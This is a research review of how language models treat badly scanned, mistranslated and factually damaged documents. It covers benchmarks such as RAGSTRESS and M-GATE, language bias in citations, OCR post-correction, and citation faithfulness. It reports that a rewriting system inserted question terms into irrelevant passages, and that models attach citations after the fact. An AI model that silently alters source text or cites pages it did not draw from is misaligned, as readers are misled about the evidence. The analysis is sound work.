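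Any check that translates a text back can also miss an error because the second translation repairs it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, reviews the evidence. In early work, a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. Round-trip scores track a translation system's overall quality but are a much weaker guide to the quality of a single sentence. In a study of 52 users, back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations. But in a study with physicians, it caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did.

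### How well GPT-5.2 marks errors

General-purpose models can also mark translation errors when they have the source text. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, used test questions that DeepL had translated into other European languages. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 items across nine languages, and the researchers compared the translators' marks with those of several models.

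GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors that the professionals had marked. Its span F1, which combines that share with the share of its own marks that matched a professional's, was 0.55 out of 1. Together these figures imply that about seven in ten of its marks matched. The next best system, a specialized one, had a span F1 of 0.28. Some of the disagreement was about where an error begins and ends. Each language had only one professional, so nobody knows how closely two would have agreed.

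The team then looked at how eight language models answered the translated questions. When a translation contained a marked error, the models were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, even after the researchers accounted for whether the model had solved the English version. This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may be harder in other ways. But some errors clearly could change the answer. In a Slovenian math problem, feet had become meters, and in a Danish question, a stopping distance had become a stopping time.

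The drop is modest given that GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the cases, so most of the marked errors probably made little difference to the answer. An assistant that rejected every page with a translation error would discard a lot of usable text.

One example shows why the source text matters. An English question contained "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. Someone with only the German text would naturally blame the translator for the author's mistake.

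### Checking a text on its own

A model that lacks the original text can still look for sentences that read badly. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well models do this in 30 languages. Linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half of them ungrammatical, and 53 models had to classify each one as correct or as containing a grammar or spelling mistake.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the typical model was no better than chance. On average, the models accepted 56% of the ungrammatical sentences and flagged 46% of the correct ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a sentence was ungrammatical.

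The team chose these sentences for their difficulty, keeping the hardest of those that fooled at least two of five models. The models it rechecked scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors that weren't selected for difficulty. A current model asked to check a page will therefore probably notice "Tbe bridge has opened itself", although M-GATE didn't include scanning errors. An assistant answering a question may not check for errors.

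Grammar is a poor guide to whether a text's facts are right. One Finnish sentence in *M-GATE* has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but the reader can still tell where the travelers were going.

Burkert and colleagues also tested which kinds of meaning strong models still lose in translation by sending 133 new English sentences and short passages through seven languages, from Polish to Fijian, and back. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived, which suggests that older error rates for these details overstate the risk with the best current models, at least in short texts. The most consistent failure was the loss of who had done what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" can come back as "the concerns were dismissed", and nothing in that sentence shows that the original said who dismissed them.

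## How do current models weigh damaged and foreign-language sources?

The companies that build assistants publish only brief, general guidance on how their models should treat documents and search results, so experiments are better evidence of what the models do. In these experiments, models often accept a well-written page with a wrong answer, and many cite a page less reliably when it isn't in the language of the question.

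### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document asks Claude to use good judgement about search results, shared documents and the output of software tools. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool without clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of "low-quality or unreliable websites". It should treat instructions in any of these sources as information, not as commands.

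The passage doesn't define "low-quality", which could mean that a site's statements are often false or that its pages are messy. A model that took it the second way would discount the harbour authority's badly scanned report. The lack of detail is partly deliberate, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, which often fail in situations nobody foresaw.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, from 2024, told models to assume that attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. "Untrusted" is mainly a security term here, meaning that a web page has no authority to instruct the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes the chain of command, the Spec's core framework, as a way to decide which instructions apply. But a page with no authority over the model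 may still be an excellent source for a date. The August 2026 update comes closer to addressing accuracy, since it clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Fluent pages with wrong answers

In October 2026 Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, published a test of how models respond to damaged documents. They started with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, and turned its 14,042 questions into short reference articles. Each article repeats the question and the four options, names the correct one and adds that the information comes from authoritative references. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then wrote versions with four kinds of damage:

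- **Wrong answer:** the article confidently names a wrong option as the correct one.
- **Contradiction:** the article names the right option, then adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- **Number typo:** a number in the right answer loses a digit, gains one or has two swapped, but the option's letter stays correct.
- **Off-topic text:** two or three irrelevant sentences follow the article.

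Each kind of damage came in subtle, moderate and obvious forms, making 12 damaged versions of every article. Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: no documents, clean articles only, each of the 12 damaged versions, and all the versions mixed together. The software retrieved the five closest articles for every question, and the prompt included no warning that they might be wrong.

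The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Articles | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
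| Number typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Every model scored at least 98.6% with clean articles, where the task required little more than copying a letter. When the articles contained wrong answers, Opus 4.6 scored about 75% and Qwen3-32B about 30%, although Qwen had scored higher than Opus without any documents.

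A false article doesn't help, so about the best a model can do is answer as if it hadn't read it. Given false articles, Opus came within four points of its score without documents, while Qwen fell 53 points short of its own. Opus did use what it read, since clean articles raised its score from 78.6% to 99.7%. It seems to have relied on the article mainly when it didn't know the answer, which is roughly the right approach under Bayes' rule.

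A low score in the "wrong answer" row doesn't by itself prove bad judgement. If documents are nearly always right, a model that follows them will nearly always be right too, and this condition contains no correct articles. A fairer question is how many false articles a model can tolerate before it would do better without any. If a share f of the articles give wrong answers and the rest are clean, then:

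expected accuracy = (1 − f) × accuracy with clean articles + f × accuracy with wrong answers

Qwen scores lower with the articles than with no documents once 24% of the articles are false. The threshold is 27% for Sonnet 4, 46% for DeepSeek R1, 79% for Llama and 84% for Opus. Llama's threshold is high only because it answers so few questions correctly without documents. Opus's caution lowered its score on clean articles by at most 0.3 points, so it would outscore Qwen once more than about one article in 150 was false.

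Contradictions were almost as harmful as plain wrong answers for some models. Sonnet 4 did no better when the article contained both the right and wrong answers than when it contained only the wrong one. Four of the five models did worst on moderate contradictions. Sonnet 4 scored 41% on these and about 56% on both subtle and obvious ones. Haiku set these levels and nobody checked them, so the dip may come from how it wrote the moderate versions.

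The severity of a wrong answer made almost no difference to the models' scores. The wrong answers ranged from the option most easily confused with the correct one to a clearly inferior option, yet each model's score stayed within about three points across the levels. A careful reader would presumably have rejected more of the obvious errors.

In the mixed collection, about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged, but seven of the 13 versions of each article give only the right answer. Even so, Sonnet 4 did worse with these documents than without any, and Qwen did slightly worse.

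Yang and colleagues warn that the models have probably seen MMLU questions in training, which makes their memory unusually useful in this test. Even Opus would probably repeat a wrong year for the opening of an obscure bridge, because it couldn't rely on memory. The newest model tested, Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, so the results may understate what the leading models can do now.

### Why the typo result is not reassuring

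The typo condition is meant to represent data-entry and scanning errors, and the models scored 89–96% on it. But they only had to choose the right letter, and the damaged articles still contained it.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Harlow Ferry bridge opened, and option C is 1893. The damaged article reads, "the correct answer is C) 1839". A model that copies the letter scores a point whether or not it detected the swapped digits. The question also shows the undamaged date, 1893, beside the letter C. A user who asks an assistant for the date gives no options, so a model that relied on the same article would answer 1839.

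Many MMLU answers contain no number, especially in subjects such as law and philosophy. A number typo probably did little or no harm in those articles, which would also raise the scores.

The scores were still 3.5 to 10 points lower than with clean articles, and the drop is hard to interpret. Some typos may have turned the right answer into one of the other options. Some models may have noticed that the number didn't match and rejected the whole article, including the correct letter. That would be over-discounting, but the results don't show how often it happened.

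The "wrong answer" row is a better guide to what happens when a scanning error changes 1893 to 1898, because nothing else in the prompt gives the true date.

### Does confidence fall when the evidence is bad?

A model that can't tell whether a page is right can still lower its confidence in its answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do this. They took science, trivia and arithmetic questions that came with a correct supporting text, altered the texts in several ways, and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level.

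These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Supporting text | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Original | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the sentences missing | 94.8% | 82% |
| Original, plus false versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Every sentence replaced by a false version | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text from a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

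False texts lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 5 points and its accuracy by 5.5 points compared with no text, so its confidence moved in the right direction. But its confidence was far too high throughout, and a user who was told "87.5%" would have received a wrong answer about a third of the time. Missing sentences lowered accuracy by 9.5 points compared with the full text but lowered confidence by only 3.8 points, which was too little.

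GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic. When its supporting text contained false reasoning, its confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. False texts had no consistent effect on confidence across both models and the three ways of measuring it. Only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow Bayesian principles. That is probably true, but the test isn't clean because it averages a model's confidence in whatever answer it chooses. A reader who is 90% sure of 1893 and then sees strong evidence for 1898 may reasonably end up 90% sure of 1898. The test would record no change in confidence, even though the reader no longer believes the answer is 1893. A better test would ask for the probability of the same answer before and after the model reads the page.

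GPT-4o lost only one point of accuracy on partly false texts that kept all their true sentences, which is encouraging for anyone with a badly scanned page. In further tests, performance declined gradually as false sentences replaced true ones, then fell sharply when no true ones remained. Contradictions hurt the models in *RAGSTRESS* much more, probably because each one ended with a direct statement that another option was correct, whereas true sentences outnumbered false ones by two to one in the study of partly false texts.

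Kim and colleagues also varied the source of the texts, which always contained the right answer. Some came from a reputable authority and others from an anonymous post or a private individual. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was an authority, but their answers were slightly less accurate. These models are now old, and no newer ones were tested this way.

### Relevance and style

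*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an influential early study, found that a page's relevance affected models' answers much more than signs of its quality did. Wan and colleagues collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs supporting each answer. They gave a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model gave the answer that paragraph supported, across pairings with opposing paragraphs, each shown in both orders.

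For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs whose embeddings were close to the question's won more often. Readability scores made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made a paragraph win considerably more often.

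The study also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. Garbled text usually has high perplexity. Llama 2 slightly preferred paragraphs with low perplexity, and the effect varied from model to model. This hints that odd-looking text loses a little weight, but perplexity also depends on subject and vocabulary, and the sample was ordinary web pages with few bad scans.

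We can infer even less about damage from the readability result. The formula counts words per sentence and syllables per word, so "Tbe bridge opened" gets the same score as "The bridge opened".

When Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with. An assistant's stated trust in a page may therefore be a poor guide to how it uses the page.

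That study gave the models no web addresses, dates or publishers' names. Schuster and colleagues later found that models do respond to a named source, such as a government agency or a social media user, though repetition could outweigh this effect. The early finding is therefore best read as a result about writing style, from models that were current in 2023.

Older research on whether models rely on their memory or on retrieved text is confusing, partly because later papers summarize it differently. Wan and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Longpre and colleagues as evidence that models largely accept retrieved text. Yang and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that models rely too much on memory, and add that Xie and colleagues found both behaviors, depending on how the conflict between memory and text was presented. The large differences between models in *RAGSTRESS* make a single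 general answer unlikely.

### The same document in nine languages

Models also treat a document differently depending on its language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing the language of one document and keeping everything else the same.

1. OpenAI's o3 model reads several English web pages relevant to a question and writes a short answer, with a citation for each statement.
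2. Other models check that the cited page supports the statement and is the best match among the pages. This leaves 792 statements.
3. Google Translate translates the cited page into one of eight languages. The question, the statement and the other pages stay in English.
4. The model being tested reads all the pages and the statement, up to the point where the citation number belongs. It passes if the number it considers most likely is the right one.

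The table shows the percentage of correct citations for four of the six open-weight models, and the average for all six.

| Language of the cited page | Aya 23 8B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 74.2 |
| Spanish | 49.1 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| Bengali | 27.2 | 65.4 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 56.2 |
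| Swahili | 22.4 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 67.3 | 50.3 |

Every model did best when the source page was in English. Scores fell by an average of about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French and 24 for Swahili, with the largest drop when the page was in the middle of the input. The other pages were in English, so a model that chose the wrong page credited an English source with information it had learned, or should have learned, from a foreign-language one.

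A second experiment used one relevant and one irrelevant Wikipedia passage for each of 231 English questions. The irrelevant passages were usually on a related topic, so they were realistic distractions. Models chose the relevant passage less often when only that passage was in another language than when both were in English. They chose it more often when only the irrelevant passage was in another language.

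However, the models don't always favor English. Ki and colleagues also translated the questions and had o3 write its answers in the same languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, citation accuracy was highest when the cited page was in the language of the question and all the others were in English. The models therefore seem mainly to prefer pages in the language of the question.

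These results measure citation accuracy, which is related to trust but distinct from it. A model could treat a Swahili page as reliable and still attach the wrong citation to the statement. The main experiment also didn't use pages chosen to contradict one another, so it doesn't show which page a model would rely on if an English page gave 1898 and a Swahili page gave 1893.

The test also requires the model to choose a citation immediately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found that the choice formed about two-thirds of the way through the layers and rarely changed after that. A model that first compares the pages in writing may do better. Leading commercial models might too, but the test covered only open-weight models because it requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

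### Is a preference for English reasonable?

One good argument for giving a translated page less weight is that translation sometimes changes details, but this can't explain most of what Ki and colleagues found. They report that the preference for English had no meaningful correlation with translation quality and persisted when they used a different translation system. A model that was allowing for translation errors should also have given less weight to machine-translated Korean pages when the question was in Korean. Instead, pages in the language of the question generally had an advantage.

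The task also depended mostly on the gist of a page. Good translation between English and Spanish seldom damages the gist, so an 8-point loss is hard to justify as caution.

Another possible explanation is that the models read some languages poorly. This fits the large losses in Bengali and Swahili, especially for Aya, which officially supports neither. It fits less well with the losses in French and Spanish, which these models presumably read well. Poor reading of Swahili justifies uncertainty about what a Swahili page says, but it doesn't justify citing an irrelevant English page instead.

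On the real web, an assistant that prefers English may also choose the wrong copy. The foreign pages in this experiment were translated from English, but a Korean page about a Korean town is probably the original, and an English page about the town may well be a translation of it. Suppose the assistant reads 1893 on the Korean page and 1898 on its English translation. If the translator gets the last digit of a year wrong 5% of the time and the assistant misreads a Korean page 1% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the original gives 1893. The author's reliability doesn't affect these odds, because both pages depend on the same author.

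The English version deserves more weight only if the translator makes fewer mistakes than the assistant does when reading the original. That could be true when a small model reads Swahili, but it is unlikely when a leading model reads a date in Korean, where the year is usually written in the same digits as in English. A fair discount would also vary from detail to detail.

The discount these models apply is mostly unfair. It is larger for languages with less text online, roughly where caution is most justified, but the models apply it to whole pages, regardless of how good the translation is or whether the page is a translation at all.

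### Clumsy text with intact facts

The simplest test of over-discounting would add scanning errors or awkward grammar to a sound page without changing its facts, then measure how much less a model relied on it. None of these experiments does this, but the closest evidence suggests the effect is small. In *RAGSTRESS*, off-topic text lowered the models' scores by at most five points, and usually by about one. In Wan and colleagues' study, readability made no difference and perplexity made only a small one.

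But off-topic sentences are well written and easy for a model to skip, unlike a misread word in the sentence that contains the answer. Heavy damage might also make a page harder to understand, and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like distrust even if the model gave the page full weight.

Models may also be more suspicious when their task is to look for defects. The agent that searched the Slovak web wrongly reported a network of mostly sound sites as a machine-translated farm. A model answering an ordinary question may never consider whether its sources are translations, and it would then give a clumsy page less weight only if it found the page hard to read.

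## Should an assistant repair a damaged passage?

Suppose an assistant finds only the worst copy of the Harlow Ferry sentence: "Tbe bridge of Harlow Boat has opened itself the 14 May 1898 and costed £43,000." It could easily turn this into good English, but the year and the cost would still be wrong, and readers would no longer see the clumsy wording that might have prompted them to check.

The assistant has five main options, and it can combine them.

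| Response | Cost | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Find the original | Extra searching, and the original may be offline or lost | The answer depends on a name, number, date or quotation |
| Translate it afresh | Needs the text in its first language, and can add new errors | The original is available but the existing translation is poor |
| Keep it with a label | The answering model may ignore or misread the label | No better copy exists and the damage is uncertain |
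| Correct it openly | A wrong guess can pass for a fact | Only one other reading is possible |
| Discard it | Loses whatever was true in it | The assistant already has the copy it was made from, or can't tell what the passage is about |

A fresh translation has to start from the original-language text. Translating a garbled English page back into Portuguese and then into English again only adds two more translations.

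### A rewriter that saw the question

DKM-RAG, a system that answers questions from documents in several languages, illustrates the danger of silent repair. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) proposes it for models that answer best when the documents are in the language of the question.

1. A search model retrieves relevant passages in any language.
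2. A translation program puts them into the language of the question.
3. A language model rewrites each translation. It sees the question, and its prompt tells it to cut repetition, bring out relevant information and draw on its own knowledge.
4. The answering model receives both the plain translations and the rewritten versions.

Average scores rose with DKM-RAG. On Korean questions, Aya Expanse 8B scored 55.0 with it and 49.7 with plain translations. The score is the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appear in the model's response, so an answer with a wrong detail can still earn partial credit. If the correct answer is "1893", a model that answers "1898" gets half marks, because its response contains "189" but not "893".

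*Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (Moon, Kim and Verma, 2025) reports a manual check of 1,855 passages rewritten by DKM-RAG, five for each of 371 Korean questions. In 214 of them (11.5%), the rewriter had added a name, place or date that was in the question but not in the original passage.

One question asked when Gwisil Boksin, a seventh-century Korean general, died. The search returned a passage about the English novelist Rumer Godden, who died on 8 November 1998. The rewriter turned this into a statement that Gwisil Boksin died on that date, and the answering model gave it as the most likely answer. The original passage was accurate and easy to read but irrelevant to the question, and the rewriting made it look like direct evidence.

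The 11.5% may include correct additions, as when a rewriter replaces "it" with the name of the bridge the passage is about. It also leaves out errors that don't involve the question's wording, so it isn't the share of passages that became false. In a Finnish example of such an error, the rewriter changed the description of *Apocalypse Now* from a war film to a romantic comedy.

Rewriting a passage can corrupt individual facts and still raise the average score, because the model doing the rewriting can add correct answers from its training. In Moon and colleagues' own tests, DKM-RAG did better than plain translation with all six models on one set of Korean questions and worse with all six on another. Even when an added answer is correct, it didn't come from the page, so citing the page for it would be misleading.

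### Labels instead of rewriting

Moon and colleagues propose a system called QTT-RAG, which scores each translation but doesn't change it.

1. A search model finds relevant Wikipedia passages and keeps the best five.
2. Passages already in the language of the question go through untouched. NLLB, a small open translation model, translates the others.
3. Llama 3.1 8B compares each translation with its original and scores it from 0 to 5 on meaning, grammar and fluency.
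4. The software attaches the three scores to the translation and leaves the text alone.
5. The prompt tells the answering model to rely first on passages written in the question's language, then on translations in order of score, and to be careful with doubtful information.

The third step is a simple form of quality estimation, so it needs the original text.

The researchers compared QTT-RAG with plain translation, DKM-RAG and a filter that discarded any translation scoring below 3.5 on all three criteria. They averaged the results over six answering models.

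| Questions | Plain translation | Rewritten (DKM-RAG) | Low scores discarded | Scores attached (QTT-RAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, XOR-TyDi | 38.5 | 35.9 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| Korean, MKQA | 31.1 | 33.1 | 32.5 | 36.6 |
| Finnish, XOR-TyDi | 56.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| Chinese, MKQA | 29.7 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 30.0 |

In Korean, labeling passages with scores beat every alternative with all six models. The Finnish results were mixed. Aya Expanse 8B scored 55.4 with the labels, 60.1 with plain translation and 61.0 with the filter. In Chinese, three of the six models did better with plain translation. The labels had little chance to help there, because only 5% of the Chinese passages were translations, compared with 22.7% in the matching Korean set.

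The large Korean gain is a little suspicious. Labels on fewer than a quarter of the passages raised the average by more than five points, so the new prompt may have contributed to the gain along with the scores. The study did not test random scores, which would have separated the two effects. The answering models were also small, with 2.4 to 14 billion parameters. A leading model of late 2026 can usually read the English original and may need neither the translation nor the label.

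The scores can also be badly wrong. One of the paper's examples of a good translation is a Korean passage about the US president John Tyler, which scored 4.5 for meaning, 4.8 for grammar and 4.5 for fluency. The Korean text says Tyler was vice president from 1841 to 1845, but the original gives those as the years of his presidency and says he was vice president only briefly. A Finnish passage scored 4.5 on every measure, although it changed "to 10,000" war criminals to "over 10,000".

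Two of the three scores, grammar and fluency, measure only surface damage. A label describing the likely errors would be more useful, for example "machine-translated from Chinese, large sums not checked". The instruction to trust passages in the question's language first is also doubtful, because a Korean page about an American president may be a translation.

### Correcting scanned text

Language models can correct many scanning errors without seeing the page. In Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, four teams corrected OCR text from English, French and German books and newspapers. The best system, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, reduced the share of wrong characters from 2.26% to 0.50%. Its developers had trained it further on about 80 billion tokens, mostly from the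 library's historical documents.

The noisiest texts improved most, with one set going from 5.46% to 0.82%. The cleanest set went only from 0.40% to 0.29%, and one team's system left the French texts slightly worse than before. Simple arithmetic explains why clean text is risky. Let e be the share of details that are wrong, f the share of wrong details that the model fixes and b the share of correct details that it spoils. Correction reduces the number of errors only if:

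e × f > (1 − e) × b

Suppose a model fixes 80% of the errors in a text and spoils 1% of the correct details. If the text has 1,000 details, repair would reduce 50 errors to about 20, but it would increase five errors to about 11. At these rates, repair reduces the number of errors only if more than about 1.2% of the details are wrong to begin with.

Character error rates can hide serious mistakes. The competition ignored capitals and punctuation because its main aim was to make archives searchable, so a system that changed "£48,000" to "$48,000" would have lost no points. Models also tend to modernize old text. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) gives the example of a model changing the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". It concludes that correction by language models appears counterproductive for scholars who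 need the exact original wording.

Knowing where the errors are isn't enough to fix them. In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the exact location of every error and asked for a replacement for each. The replacements raised the error rate from 2.75% to 5.62%. Of the 3,261 that changed the text, only 331 were right.

Fonseca Cacho had more success with a tool called EditVeto. A language model rewrites the whole passage, software aligns the result with the scan character by character, and a small trained model keeps or reverses each change. EditVeto reduced errors for all five rewriting models in the first test. For Qwen2.5-72B, the error rate fell from 1.49% to 1.06%. But EditVeto raised the competition winner's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of that system's changes were correct and reversing them added errors.

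A small model can learn to correct scanned text. In *REVISE*, Shim, Hong and Lim (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to restore 30,000 Wikipedia samples that they had deliberately damaged by dropping, adding and swapping characters, splitting and joining words, and running newspaper-style columns together. Correcting real documents with this model improved search by 1.3% on one collection. The paper reports a 17.3% improvement on another, although its detailed results imply about 13%. Question answering improved by 0.4–2.6%.

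When GPT-4o mini compared 100 corrected texts from the first collection with the raw OCR output, it chose the corrected version 94 times. That is a much bigger difference than the 1.3% gain in search, and neither result shows whether names and numbers were right. Shim and colleagues also trained versions that each corrected a single kind of error. Some of these made search worse than no correction, apparently because they changed correct text when it contained few errors of the kind they were trained to correct.

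Correction can still be worth doing for a large archive. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) reports that correction reduced word errors in Swiss newspapers by up to 61% and improved search results. Larger models corrected the text more reliably. An archive can use corrected text to find a page and still show the reader the scan, which limits the harm from a bad correction.

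### When the text alone isn't enough

OCR can get every character right and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract with 90 days and $5,000 crossed out and replaced by a deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. The OCR output omitted the crossing-out and gave "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The answering model attributed the duplicate figures to drafting errors. A model that silently removed one number from each pair could have left the wrong deadline in a contract that looked correct.

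The contract illustrates a problem that their benchmark, InduOCRBench, measures. The benchmark contains 570 business documents, most of them chosen because they are hard to scan. Ten OCR systems converted the documents to text, and GPT-5 answered questions from the results. For documents whose formatting carried meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only about 53% of the answers were correct. The researchers wrote the questions for this group by hand to ask about things like underlined or red text, so the gap is probably wider than most users would see.

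On watermarked documents, by contrast, OCR accuracy was 80.5%, but 90.2% of GPT-5's answers were correct because it could work around misread characters when the rest of the passage was intact. An assistant therefore often gains little by repairing ordinary surface damage before it reads a page.

If a passage has lost its formatting, an assistant should probably check the page image for particular details and rely on the text for the rest. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 page images instead of text, its accuracy on formatting questions rose from 40% to 52%, but its accuracy across all the documents fell from 74% to 53%. Newer models may read images better.

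A better transcription can also make pages much easier to find. Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval or Representation?*, kept the same word-matching search method and changed only how they turned pages into text. Across 15 languages, better transcription and language-specific processing, such as splitting Japanese text into words, put the right page in the top five results up to 8.9 percentage points more often. On pages full of figures, the gain was up to 31.1 points. This closed most of the gap with newer search models that work from page images. The gains are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best settings for each language using that language's test scores. Much of the gain on pages full of figures came from adding descriptions of the figures, which goes beyond transcription.

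In *Reading Beyond OCR Noise*, Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues (2026) built a search system for about 200,000 pages of Punjabi, Hindi and English records from the legislative assembly of Punjab, India. On a 20-page sample, their own OCR program read 80% of words correctly and Gemini 3.1 read 90%. But replacing their program with Gemini raised the search score only from 0.810 to 0.825.

Searching again helped far more. In their system, a model checks whether the retrieved text can answer the question and, if not, rewords the query and searches again. With up to three searches instead of one, the answer score (F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer) rose from about 0.18 to 0.35. The higher score is still low, and rewording a query can help even when the scans are perfect.

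The two studies are compatible because their source texts and search methods differed. Asenov and colleagues started with transcriptions that sometimes left out whole figures, and their search method needed matching words. Deshpande and colleagues searched by meaning, which tolerates some misspelling, and even the weakest text in the main Punjab comparison had about 96% of its characters right. Neither study shows whether details on the retrieved pages were correct.

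When answering a single question, an assistant should usually look for another copy, or for the scan itself, before trying to repair the text. A new transcription of the scan can recover a digit that the old one got wrong, whereas a language model working only from the old text has to guess it.

### When a correction is safe

A correction is reasonably safe if it meets four conditions:

- **The existing text can't be right.** "Tbe" isn't a word, but 1898 is a perfectly possible year.
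- **Only one other reading fits**, and a known type of error explains the change. Scanners often confuse "b" and "h", for example.
- **The evidence comes from the document or its original**, not from the user's question. A model that corrects text shouldn't see the question at all.
- **The assistant keeps the original wording**, so that a reader can reverse the change.

Numbers often fail the second condition. Suppose the page about the bridge also lists costs of £30,000 for stone and £18,000 for labor. These add up to £48,000, but the page gives the total as £43,000. A scanner that confuses 3 and 8 could have misread either the total or the labor cost, which might have been £13,000. If the page also gives the total in words, as "forty-eight thousand pounds", the assistant can safely correct the total to £48,000.

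An assistant should use evidence from another page to decide its answer, but not to change the text of the damaged page. If the damaged page gives 1898 and a second page gives 1893, the assistant may have good reason to prefer 1893. But if it changes the date on the damaged page to 1893 and then treats the two pages as agreeing, it has counted the second page twice and hidden the conflict between them.

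The simplest way to make corrections reversible is to leave the passage unchanged and keep a separate list of proposed changes. Software can produce the list by comparing the original with the model's corrected version character by character, as EditVeto does. This comparison also catches changes the model didn't mention. For the bridge, if the page's heading reads "Harlow Ferry", the list might look like this.

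| Text as found | Proposed reading | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbe | The | Not a word; scanners confuse "b" and "h" | Corrected |
| Harlow Boat | Harlow Ferry | The heading has "Ferry", which translation could turn into "Boat" | Corrected |
| 1898 | 1893 | Another page gives 1893 | Left as found, conflict noted |
| £43,000 | £48,000 | Stone and labor add up to £48,000, but the labor figure could be the wrong one | Left as found, marked as doubtful |

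Each entry should also record where the words appear in the passage. A reader who disagrees with one correction can then restore the text from the first column and keep the other corrections.

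## How should an assistant cite and quote a damaged source?

An assistant often can't find the original of a damaged page or safely correct the damage, but it still has to answer the user. It will normally link to the page, so a reader can check whether the assistant reported the page correctly, but not whether the page matches the original. Any warning about a mismatch has to go in the answer itself. Quotations need extra care, because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's exact words.

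### Support and faithfulness

A citation is supported if the cited page states the claim attached to it, and faithful if the model drew the claim from that page. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and then attach whichever page seems to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. If the page does name Berlin as the capital, the citation is supported but unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether or not the citation is faithful, so the reader can't see the difference.

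A headline figure for "faithfulness" may measure any of three things, because papers define the word differently. Wallat and colleagues call support "correctness", and their formal definition of a faithful citation requires both support and a causal link. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, uses "faithfulness" to mean support. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) call a statement faithful if it follows from the material the model received, even if that material was wrong.

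None of them is truth. Suppose the Harlow Ferry bridge opened in 1893 and the assistant cites a bad scan that reads 1898.

| Answer | Where the model got it | Supported | Faithful | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1898." | The scan | Yes | Yes | No |
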